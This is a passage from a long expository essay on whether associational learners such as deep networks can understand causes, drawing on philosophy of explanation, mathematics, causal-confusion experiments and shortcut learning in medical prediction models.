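Peter Lipton argued in a 2009 essay that people can understand why something happens without an explanation. As Khalifa reconstructs the argument, Lipton identifies understanding with the benefits of explanations: knowledge of causes, necessity, possibility and how things fit a common pattern. On this view, if we can get one of these benefits in another way, we can have understanding without an explanation.

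One of Lipton's examples is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Someone who plays with it may come to understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky without being able to put this into words. Strevens replies that this person grasps an explanation but can't express it.

Lipton also uses Galileo's argument that heavy objects fall no faster than light ones. If they did fall faster, a light object tied to a heavy one with a rope should slow it down, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy object alone. But the pair is also heavier, so it should fall faster. This contradiction shows that heavy objects don't fall faster, and Galileo reaches it without saying what makes anything fall. Lipton thinks that someone who follows this argument understands why acceleration doesn't depend on mass. Strevens replies that the argument relies on an intuition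 that the rope has no influence on how things fall. On his view, the person has grasped part of an explanation if that intuition is part of the correct physical explanation, and otherwise only feels that they understand.

The weakest of the examples is a boxing match in which the better boxer, Malloy, has agreed to lose in the tenth round, but a lucky punch knocks him out in the fifth. Lipton thinks a spectator who knows only about the agreement understands why Malloy's opponent won. Strevens thinks the spectator has the wrong explanation, which is hard to deny because the agreement played no part in the knockout.

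Khalifa accepts that Lipton's examples involve some understanding but argues that in each case a correct explanation would provide more. He also shows that a sound deduction may provide no understanding. For example, the premises "either parity is conserved in strong interactions or unicorns exist" and "unicorns do not exist" entail that parity is conserved in strong interactions. Anyone can follow this argument without learning anything about why parity is conserved.

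### The lookup table and the room

A machine that correctly answered every question of the form "What would happen if…?" would seem to meet Woodward's condition. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that does something similar by storing every sensible conversation of up to an hour and looking up each reply. Block concluded that such a machine would have no intelligence, however well it talked, because the intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who wrote them.

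A table of this kind could also list the result of every intervention on a flagpole. Woodward's condition would exclude such a table only if it required the answers to come from some representation of what depends on what. Pearl points out that the table would soon be too big to build, but Block's example still shows that giving correct answers is not the same as understanding.

John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, also separates the two. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book that pairs Chinese inputs with Chinese outputs. To people outside, the answers look like a fluent speaker's. Searle argued that the person understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. A common reply is that the person is only part of a system, which includes the rule book, and that the whole system does understand. Searle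 answered that the person could memorise the book, and so become the whole system, and still not understand any Chinese.

Searle's example is about understanding a language, which Khalifa excludes from the debate about understanding why. But suppose the people outside the room ask in Chinese what will happen to the shadow if they shorten the flagpole, and get the right answer. On an account based on ability, that answer would count in favour of saying that the room understands why the shadow changes. For Strevens, it would depend on whether the room has anything like a mind that can grasp an explanation. On any of these accounts, the person inside has not come to understand why the shadow changes, and neither has someone who copies out a chatbot's correct answer without following it.

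### Mathematics, where nothing causes anything

Understanding why something is true doesn't always seem to require knowing causes. Nothing causes a theorem to be true, yet mathematicians regard understanding why theorems are true as the purpose of their work. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston: "What we are producing is human understanding."

The point became a public dispute in September 2026. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists accepted that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce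 true-or-false verdicts faster than people can absorb the ideas behind them. Their complaint is mainly about what people understand, and they don't argue that a system that finds a proof has failed to understand it.

*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains replies from two mathematicians. Timothy Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. These examples show only that people can build on results without understanding them. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, accepted the distinction between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why.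 But he thought it strange for mathematicians to blame machines for producing so many results when their own institutions had rewarded output for decades.

A childhood memory of another Fields medallist illustrates the distinction. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about eleven by studying the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 have differences 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences between those are 12, 18, 24, and the differences between those are 6 and 6. Gowers found by trial that repeatedly taking differences of successive nth powers eventually gives the same number every time, n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1).

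At that point he had a reliable pattern and could have used it to predict correctly. The pattern holds because (x + 1)ⁿ − xⁿ equals nxⁿ⁻¹ plus lower powers of x. Each round of differences therefore lowers the highest power by one and multiplies its coefficient by the old power. After n rounds, only n × (n − 1) × … × 1 is left. Someone who sees this can also say what would happen with a different starting sequence. Five times the cubes would lead to 30, and the cubes plus the squares would still lead to 6, because the differences of the squares reach zero by the third round.

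The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that a proof explains a theorem if it refers to a characterising property of something the theorem mentions and makes clear that the result depends on that property. Here, the property is the highest power and its coefficient. M-Phi's *The beauty (?) of mathematical proofs* (2015) describes Steiner's notion of dependence as a non-causal counterpart of causation. Although nobody can intervene on a number, Woodward's questions about what would have been different still make sense in mathematics.

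Mathematics can also help to explain physical events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of the gaps in the asteroid belt. An analysis of the orbits shows that some regions are unstable, so an asteroid that starts there will almost certainly leave. This is a weaker case against the causal view than the theorems are, because Jupiter's gravity still has to move the asteroids.

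So understanding why something is true requires knowing what it depends on, and causation is one kind of dependence. For storms, drugs and flagpoles, the relevant dependence is usually causal. AI's success in mathematics is therefore limited evidence for or against Pearl's charge, because theorems have no confounders, and a system can be excellent at finding proofs whether or not it can distinguish causes from correlates.

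### Freeborn's systematic understanding

Freeborn's account of April 2026 leaves causation out on purpose. Freeborn wants a deliberately thin definition that people on both sides can apply to machines, without requiring language, consciousness or anything else peculiar to humans. A system has *systematic understanding* of a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
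2. The model systematically tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Suitable "bridge principles" connect the terms of the model to the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

In Freeborn's example, a physics student wants to know how many nuclei in a sample of barium-137m will be left at a given time. The student uses the equation dN/dt = −λN as a model, in which the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei remaining. The model tracks the number because the sample follows the same pattern on average. Under the bridge principles, t is time in the laboratory, N is the expected number of nuclei, and λ comes from a measurement or a table. The half-life is about two and a half minutes, so solving the equation gives about 250 out of 1,000 nuclei left after five minutes.

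The second condition excludes Block's table. Freeborn measures memorisation by the length of a description. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list the data, L(H) the number needed to state a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the number needed to fill in the remaining details given the hypothesis. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

The decay equation compresses the readings because it stays the same length however many readings there are, while a table grows with each one. Compression is not sufficient for understanding, because a shortcut such as the background of a photograph can also compress the training data. Freeborn therefore also requires the system's predictions to stay roughly the same when somebody changes features that are irrelevant to the predicted property but leaves alone the structure that determines it. On this account, a system understands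 more when its model compresses more and withstands more of these changes.

The last two conditions are meant to rule out cases where an onlooker supplies the understanding. The bridge principles must be a fixed part of the system as it runs, so the thing that understands may be a network together with its sensors and the software that interprets its outputs. Freeborn's definition therefore allows for the reply to Searle's Chinese room argument that the whole room understands.

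In practice, it is not always clear where the system ends. Freeborn trained a small network (4,481 parameters) on points in space, each labelled with the value of a formula that is zero on the surface of a ring doughnut. Freeborn argues that the network came to understand that the surface has exactly one hole, although none of the labels was about holes. But a separate algorithm has to extract the surface before anyone can count its holes. Freeborn describes this algorithm as the investigator's tool in one footnote and as part of the system in the next. If it is the investigator's tool, the network has not derived the number of holes, and the fourth condition fails.

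Freeborn illustrates degrees of understanding with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the planets' positions and could predict where they would be in the near future by interpolation, so he understood a little. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss went further and explained this weakening with a field that spreads out evenly from a point. The area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so in three-dimensional space the field must thin out at the same rate.

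For Freeborn, each step places an accepted regularity inside a broader model. Woodward's condition would distinguish Newton's step from the others, because we can use a law of force, but not an ellipse, to work out what would happen if the sun lost half its mass. Freeborn's account doesn't capture this difference. Gauss's step shows that the force law depends on the number of dimensions of space. Nobody can change that number, so a causal account alone would leave out what Gauss added.

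Freeborn acknowledges that there could be a richer, causal kind of understanding, in which the model represents P(p | do(X = x)) and not only P(p | X = x), but does not develop the idea. Yet the test for memorisation also seems to involve causation. The barometer forecaster's rule is compact and still works with a new dial or on a different wall, so the forecaster appears to have some systematic understanding of the weather. But the rule fails the test if the changes include pushing the needle by hand. Whether the test should include this change depends on what is "irrelevant" to rain and what "determines" it, and those are causal judgements. Freeborn says only that the choice depends on our interests.

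Freeborn argues that deep networks often do understand their subjects, but in a fragmented way. The definition allows this because a network can meet it without knowing the effect of any intervention, as long as the test includes no change that breaks the correlations the network relies on.

The table below applies each account to a purely associational learner, meaning one that has only observational data and makes no causal assumptions.

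| Account | What it demands | Could a purely associational learner meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Khalifa | Knowledge of a correct explanation | Not where the explanation is causal; perhaps where it consists of a unifying pattern |
| Strevens | A grasp of a correct explanation | Not where the explanation is causal; elsewhere, only if a machine can grasp anything |
| Woodward | The ability to say how the outcome would differ under interventions | No, unless the data happen to include the answers |
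| De Regt | An explanation based on a theory whose consequences one can see without exact calculation | Not with correlations alone, because it also needs a theory |
| Lipton | Knowledge of causes, necessity, possibility or unification, however acquired | Perhaps for possibility and unification, but not for causes |
| Freeborn | A model that tracks the property without memorising it, is connected to the target and yields predictions | Yes, if the changes in the test leave the correlations intact |

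## The argument that a pattern learner cannot understand

The case against deep learning combines the gap between associations and interventions with a causal account of understanding. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Training on pairs of inputs and outputs gives a network information about associations only.
2. Associations do not determine what interventions would do.
3. Understanding why something happens requires knowing what interventions would do.
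4. Therefore, a network trained in this way does not understand why anything happens.

The causal hierarchy theorem supports the second premise. But the argument also relies on the unstated assumption that if the data do not determine the answer, the network does not know it.

### Where the training pairs come from

Suppose a hospital has two datasets on the same drug, one in which doctors decided who got it and one in which a coin flip did. A network trained on the first learns how treated patients fare, which may depend mostly on how ill they were to begin with. The same network trained on the second learns what the drug does on average, because the coin flip is unrelated to how ill patients were, and so P(recovery | drug) equals P(recovery | do(drug)). The first premise is therefore false as a general statement about curve fitting, because the same training procedure can yield an association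 or an effect, depending on the data.

Text complicates the premise further because, as Pearl came to accept, much of it already describes the results of interventions.

The critic's best reply is to narrow the premise to say that such data contain the results of interventions somebody has already made, and the network gets nothing beyond them. If nobody in the trial took half a dose, the file has no evidence about half doses, whereas a pharmacologist who knows how the drug works could make a good estimate. This is a fair point about the hospital file, but it is weaker for text, because people also write down how drugs work, and a reader can use that description to predict the result of an experiment nobody has run. The premise doesn't settle whether language models do this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

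### Guessing the right model

A network trained only on observational data might still arrive at the true causal model because its inductive bias happens to favour it. A learner biased towards fewer variables will choose, from the two coin models that produce the same record, the one without a hidden coin, and will be right whenever there is none. But if the same learner is trained on a century of barometer and rainfall records that omit air pressure, it may well choose a model in which the barometer needle affects the rain.

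A bias therefore helps only where it matches the world. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) describes several human biases that usually match it. People use the order of events as a clue to which one caused the other. They expect an event to have one cause or a few, and they assume that similar objects have similar effects, so they apply what they know about cups to bowls. Lange and Kording want machine learning to borrow such biases, but they agree with the critics that more data of the same kind does not settle causal questions. For example, students who spend the least time on their problem sets tend to get the highest marks, perhaps because they are the most able. Collecting a million more such records would not show whether a struggling student would do better by working less.

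The critic can add that a lucky guess isn't knowledge. Human biases aren't lucky guesses, because people and their ancestors acted on them and suffered when they were wrong. Engineers mostly choose a network's architecture because it predicts held-out examples well, but rival causal models that fit the same observations do equally well on that test. I find this reply convincing for a network that only predicts.

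It has less force once engineers also select systems by how well they act.

### Settling for less than causal knowledge

The third premise is the easiest to reject. Mathematicians understand theorems, which have no causes, and Freeborn's definition lets a system understand a subject without knowing the effect of any intervention. A critic could reply that these are different senses of "understand" and restate the argument without the word. The new argument would be that anyone using a system to decide what to do needs to know what their action would change, so nobody should rely on a purely associational learner to predict the effects of an action. This is easier to defend, but it is a claim about answering causal questions correctly and no longer about understanding.

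### The argument against scaling

In 2022 a version of the argument took aim at the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger networks and more data, with the same simple training objective, will be enough for general competence. It predicts that such networks will suffer from causal confusion, which means treating a mere correlate of an outcome as a cause. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a critical reply with answers from the argument's proponents, quotes the main example. ("OOD", or out-of-distribution, refers to data unlike the training data.)

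On sunny days people wear shorts and buy ice cream. A network has records of the clothes and the ice cream but not of the weather. In the original example, somebody in shorts buys ice cream with probability 90% if it is sunny and 25% if it isn't. Suppose that people in long trousers buy just as much in the same weather, so that shorts have no effect at all, and that people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 10% of other days. Here are the results for two invented towns with equal numbers of records:

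| | Sunny town | Cloudy town | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with sun | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Buy ice cream, among people in shorts | 88% | 68% | 83% |
| Buy ice cream, among everybody else | 56% | 28% | 37% |
| Buy ice cream, if everybody has to wear shorts | 77% | 38% | 58% |

A network trained on both towns together will predict 83% for anybody in shorts, which is too low for the sunny town and too high for the cloudy one. The prediction is also useless to an ice cream seller who is thinking of handing out free shorts, because doing so would raise the network's predictions from 37% to 83% without raising sales.

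More varied data won't help. If nine tenths of the records came from the cloudy town, the prediction for people in shorts would fall from 83% to 73%, and records from a hundred more towns would change it again. No mixture gives a prediction that is right in every town, because the relation between shorts and ice cream differs from town to town. Researchers call such a difference concept shift.

Labelling each record with its town would let the network learn 88% for one town and 68% for the other. That would fix the predictions but not the seller's plan, since people in shorts buy more ice cream in both towns. Recording whether it was sunny would fix both, because the network would then find 90% on sunny days and 25% on other days, with or without shorts.

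The argument adapts a remark by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that minimising the average error does not, in general, recover the causal mechanism behind an outcome. This holds even if the learner sees all the outcome's causes and trains on environments covering every possible intervention on its inputs, because the solution depends on how much of the data comes from each environment. If nearly all the pictures of handwritten digits come from environments where a digit's colour predicts its label better than its shape does, the network will use the colour.

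### Can a network work out that the sun is there?

Critics reply that deep networks can discover variables that nobody recorded. A network that also has data on sunscreen could infer that the shorts, the sunscreen and the ice cream share a hidden cause, much as Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors without seeing them. Proponents answer that a network trained on fixed data can propose such variables but can never determine which proposal is correct without labels or data from interventions. They point out that Mendel could intervene by choosing which pea plants to cross.

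They are right about Mendel, but "never" is too strong. Suppose people use sunscreen on 70% of sunny days and 5% of other days, they wear sunglasses at the same rates, and neither these habits nor wearing shorts directly influence one another. In the cloudy town the odds of sun are 1 to 4. Shorts multiply those odds by 8, and sunscreen and sunglasses by 14 each, so for somebody with all three the odds are 392 to 1. Sun is then almost certain, and it hardly matters which town the person is in. With enough traces of a hidden cause, a large network can do far better than the two-variable example suggests. But some hidden causes leave few traces, and the calculation assumes that the habits don't influence one another, which nobody can confirm from the records alone.

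Another reply is that people also learn most causal facts from testimony. Hardly anybody has tested whether the moon causes the tides. A language model does not need to work out the effect of shorts on ice cream sales from sales records if thousands of writers have mentioned that hot weather increases those sales. Pearl made a similar observation about teachers and books, but contrasted this kind of learning with a baby's experiments with toys. Lange and Kording accept both sources, since people learn causes by intervening, by watching others and by listening to explanations. A defender of the scaling argument can still ask whether a model that has read the right explanation will use it when it acts, or will recite it and continue to follow the correlation.

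*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* accepts much of the argument but not its pessimism. It argues that companies have been scaling the wrong thing, because they train models to predict a fixed collection of text, P(X | Y). Once the models have to deal with users and the world, they need to predict the consequences of their own actions A, P(X | do(A)). On this account, the problem is in the training data and the objective, which developers can change.

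### A test in video games

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested whether causal confusion shrinks as networks and datasets grow. In behaviour cloning, a network learns to imitate recorded human actions. A well-known example of causal confusion involves a driver's brake light. The light is on whenever the driver has just braked, and drivers who have just braked are usually still braking, so the network may learn to brake because the light is on.

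They first built a toy version. The network's inputs are whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three noise variables. The recorded driver always brakes for an obstacle and never otherwise. A network's score is the logarithm of its probability of braking when there is an obstacle and the light is off, minus the logarithm of its probability of braking when there is no obstacle and the light is on. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a score of about 2.2, and the reverse would give about −2.2.

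All the networks with nonlinear layers came close to the causal rule, and deeper ones did so faster. Oddly, a purely linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule solves the problem. With the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, a linear network has no false minimum to get stuck in, so longer training or different settings should have brought it to the rule. The result is therefore better evidence about how fast networks learn than about what linear networks can learn.

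The main experiment used about 500 million frames, or 7,000 hours, of people playing 3D video games. Yue and colleagues trained networks with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of the frames. Each network received the screen image and the player's earlier key presses. At 20 frames a second, players mostly press the same keys from one frame to the next, so a network can score well by repeating the last action without using the screen image.

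To measure this, they replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the key presses alone, and recorded how much the network's predictions changed. A bigger change means the network relies more on what is on the screen. This "causality score" generally rose with network size and the amount of data, except when there were only 30 million frames. The largest network also played best in a simple shooting game, where it landed 37 more hits than it took, compared with 21 to 28 more for the others.

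The score measures how much a network relies on images but not whether it relies on the right thing in them, so a network that shot at every red object would score well. The score also kept rising after the networks had begun to overfit. The toy problem was about depth, but the main experiment can't show that depth was what helped, because the four networks had 10, 20, 9 and 22 layers in order of size.

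There is a more basic limit. In the toy problem, the data include the cause, as well as moments when only one of the cause and its correlate is present. If an obstacle stays for ten frames, the brake light gives the wrong answer twice, once when the obstacle appears and once when it has just gone. Following the light therefore increases the network's training error, and more data make this clearer. But following the shorts does not increase the error when the data contain no trace of the sun. The study gives good reason to expect scale to reduce the first kind of confusion, but it does not test the second.

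Scale doesn't always help with the first kind either. In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien and colleagues (2022) trained networks to learn a robot's goals from people's preferences. The learned goals were highly sensitive to irrelevant features and to increases in the network's capacity. The preference data were limited, which fits the exception Yue and colleagues found for their smallest dataset.

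### How much people know about causes

If understanding requires knowing what interventions would do, people often fall short as well. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the best-known experiments, by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in 2002. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They rated their understanding of four of these lower after writing step-by-step explanations of how they worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with 607 participants in total.

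Some of the drop could be regression to the mean, a statistical artefact in which unusually high ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives this explanation for part of a related effect, the tendency of non-experts to overrate their skills. But regression alone would not explain why ratings drop more for mechanisms than for film plots.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding and argues that scientists may confuse the two as well. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes laypeople's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and suggests that scientists may not be so different. He thinks science still works because scientists learn to use understanding that they don't have to hold themselves. Relying on other people's experiments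 is therefore not a flaw peculiar to language models.

But the gaps in people's causal knowledge are mostly about mechanisms. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Knowing how to operate something is itself knowledge of interventions. Somebody who can't explain a toilet's siphon still knows that pressing the handle makes it flush, and that the sound of flushing doesn't move the handle. Since people know little about mechanisms, it would be unfair to demand a full structural causal model from a network. But they know much more about the effects of ordinary actions, and a purely associational learner isn't guaranteed to match them there.

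## How prediction without a causal model holds up in new conditions

A learner with no causal model can still predict well, but how long its predictions stay accurate depends on what changes between training and use.

### Three kinds of success

For the forecaster who predicts rainfall from the barometer's fall, the easiest test is new days at the same weather station. Readings outside the range of the records are harder. If the records contain falls of 1 to 10 hectopascals, predicting the rain after a fall of 5.5 is interpolation, and predicting it after a fall of 25 is extrapolation. The forecaster may also move to a desert, where the same fall brings less rain. Every reading there may lie within the old range, but the relation between the readings and the rain is different. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model learned and those in which people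 use it.

Accurate prediction within the range of the training data is weak evidence of accurate prediction outside it. Freeborn explains that most networks build their curves from straight pieces because their nonlinear function turns negative sums into zero. A network that has learned y = x² from values of x between 0 and 1 can follow the curve closely in that range. Beyond 1, it tends to continue its last straight piece, which has a slope of about 2, so at x = 3 it predicts about 5 instead of 9.

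When a model has many inputs, hardly any of its predictions are pure interpolation. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 unrelated measurements for each of 1,000 patients. The next patient has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new high or low on any given measurement, and so an 86% chance of doing so on at least one. A network that predicts accurately for such patients is already going slightly beyond its data, so it is hard to complain that it "only interpolates."

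### Why large networks do not simply memorise

Freeborn recounts the experiments that ended theorists' expectation that large networks would fail even the easiest test. A network with more weights than training examples can fit each example separately, and theorists thought that beyond a certain size it would do this instead of learning a general pattern.

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks with millions of weights on examples with random labels. The labels had no pattern to find, but the networks were large enough to memorise them and fitted them perfectly. Networks of the same design still predicted new examples well when trained on the real labels. Many functions fit the real labels but fail on new examples, so the training procedure must have an inductive bias towards functions that generalise.

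Mikhail Belkin's group in 2019 and Preetum Nakkiran's in 2021 described a pattern called double descent. As networks grow, their error on new examples falls, rises around the size at which the network can just fit every training example, and then falls again. A common explanation is that a network at this threshold has essentially one way to fit all the examples, including any errors in the data, and that doing so often requires a sharply bent curve. A larger network can fit them in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one.

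These results explain why models succeed on new examples from the same source. But a bias towards smooth or simple functions does not by itself lead a model to learn causes. If every X-ray from one hospital has a distinctive mark in the corner, the mark may be much easier to learn than the signs of a disease.

### The asthma rule

A feature like the mark in the corner is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but not once conditions change. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) traces medical shortcuts to scanners, imaging protocols, hospital routines and unbalanced groups of patients. Held-out examples from the same hospital contain the same shortcut, so using it raises a network's score on the usual test.

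The best-known medical case dates from the mid-1990s, when a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted and the others treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

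*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a program that learned human-readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had relied on the rule to send these patients home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

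Nobody saw this rule inside the neural networks, but the researchers reasonably inferred that the networks had learned it, since logistic regression had. They knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They therefore chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that graphs each feature's contribution, using data on 14,199 patients from the old project, of whom 10.86% had died. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients too get earlier or more aggressive care.

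Whether the model is wrong depends on what it is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers, who need to know what happens to patients under existing care, but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. Asthma causes changes in a patient's chances of survival, both by harming the lungs and by bringing better care, so restricting the model to causes would have left the asthma rule in place. The hospital needed to know what would happen to these patients without intensive care, which is a question about an intervention.

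### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The asthma rule came from a spreadsheet of 46 features, which a doctor can read through. Shortcuts are harder to spot in images. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share with signs of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

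Much of the higher score came from telling the two hospitals apart. Mount Sinai supplied more than nine tenths of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied four fifths of the images without it. A program that ignored the images and rated every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient would have had an AUC of 0.861. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

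The pneumonia network's performance therefore dropped less in Indiana than the two headline figures suggest. Within a single hospital, where recognising the hospital is no help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as in Indiana, and 0.733 at the NIH, which is lower.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

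| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest figure runs from 0.552 to 0.730. But the researchers set the pneumonia rates themselves, so the result is much stronger evidence that the network used a shortcut than a drop in accuracy between two hospitals that differ in many ways.

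Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network that relies on the tube could do well at any hospital and still miss untreated patients, who have no tube and most need a diagnosis.

### Newer medical models

The list of known shortcuts has grown since 2018. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) mentions the make of an MRI scanner and surgeons' marks on skin. It also describes cues that people can't easily see but that a network can use to infer a patient's sex, age or race.

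Current models often check for many diseases at once, which may create another kind of shortcut. If two conditions often occur together, a network can use signs of one as evidence for the other. *RoentMod* (2025) tests for this by editing real chest X-rays. Suppose an edit adds signs of an enlarged heart and changes nothing else. If the network then also reports fluid around the lungs, it is relying on how often the two conditions occur together. Because the edit is an intervention on the image, it can reveal shortcuts that would go unnoticed on an ordinary test set. The experiments indicate that state-of-the-art diagnostic models "may use shortcut learning".

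The concern extends to models that combine images with text, such as the one examined in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026). So although today's models are far more capable than those of 2018, a high score on images from familiar hospitals is still poor evidence that a model bases its predictions on signs of the disease.

### Would it help to use only causes?

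One remedy is to use only the causes of an outcome as inputs to the model that predicts it. The predictions then remain right however the causes shift, provided that the model uses all the direct causes, there is no hidden confounder, and the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same.

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) goes further and presents a theorem that causal features are sufficient for prediction in every new environment, and that any predictor using "spurious" features will fail in some environment. But the proof assumes that a feature with the same relation to the outcome everywhere must be a cause, and a reliable symptom can have such a relation without being a cause. Fokoué's example of a pneumonia detector treats anatomical features of an X-ray as causal, but a shadow on the lung is an effect of pneumonia, so a network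 restricted to causes could not use it.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, put the remedy to a broad test. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task they trained models in some environments and tested them both there and in a new one. They sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, where the environments were racial groups, they placed 23 of the 25 features in three groups:

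- Four were causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status.
- Another 13 were "arguably causal". Obesity is one, because it contributes to diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
- Six were anti-causal, meaning effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure.

The main comparison involved about 42,000 models. Models with all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the old environments and the new one in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less with all features than with causal features. It fell less with causal features only in predicting deaths in hospital, where the model did little more than predict the most common outcome for everybody. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had such effects.

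Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Some of these subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether students answer a question correctly, and all of those left out the skill that the question tests. That skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so this exception does not support the remedy either.

### Objections to the choice of features

Nastl and Hardt gave the causal models few features, only 5 of the 7,491 in the hospital death task, and in seven of the 16 tasks these models essentially always predicted the majority answer. Models using the larger, arguably causal feature sets are a fairer comparison. They did much better but still did not beat the models using all the features.

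In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) object that many of the supposed causes did not behave like causes. In the income task, for example, place of birth and race had some of the least stable relations to income, whereas many non-causal features hardly shifted. Either Nastl and Hardt had misclassified the features, or unmeasured confounders affected the relations. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt's study did not test whether causal predictors generalise better, because the conditions the theory requires did not hold.

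Nastl and Hardt had already made much the same point, that their results are consistent with the theory but show that such data rarely meet its assumptions. The objection therefore defends the theorem more than the proposed remedy. Someone who keeps only the causes that prove stable is selecting for stability, and could just as well select stable symptoms. Real causes can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less in California.

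In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute poor predictions in new environments to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature within every environment, yet a model trained on the pooled data predicts that it falls. Adding a feature that is informative about the hidden confounder improves the predictions, even if that feature causes nothing. The ice cream example works the same way. None of the recorded habits makes anybody buy ice cream, so a model restricted to causes would have no features left. But shorts, sunscreen and sunglasses together indicate that it is sunny.

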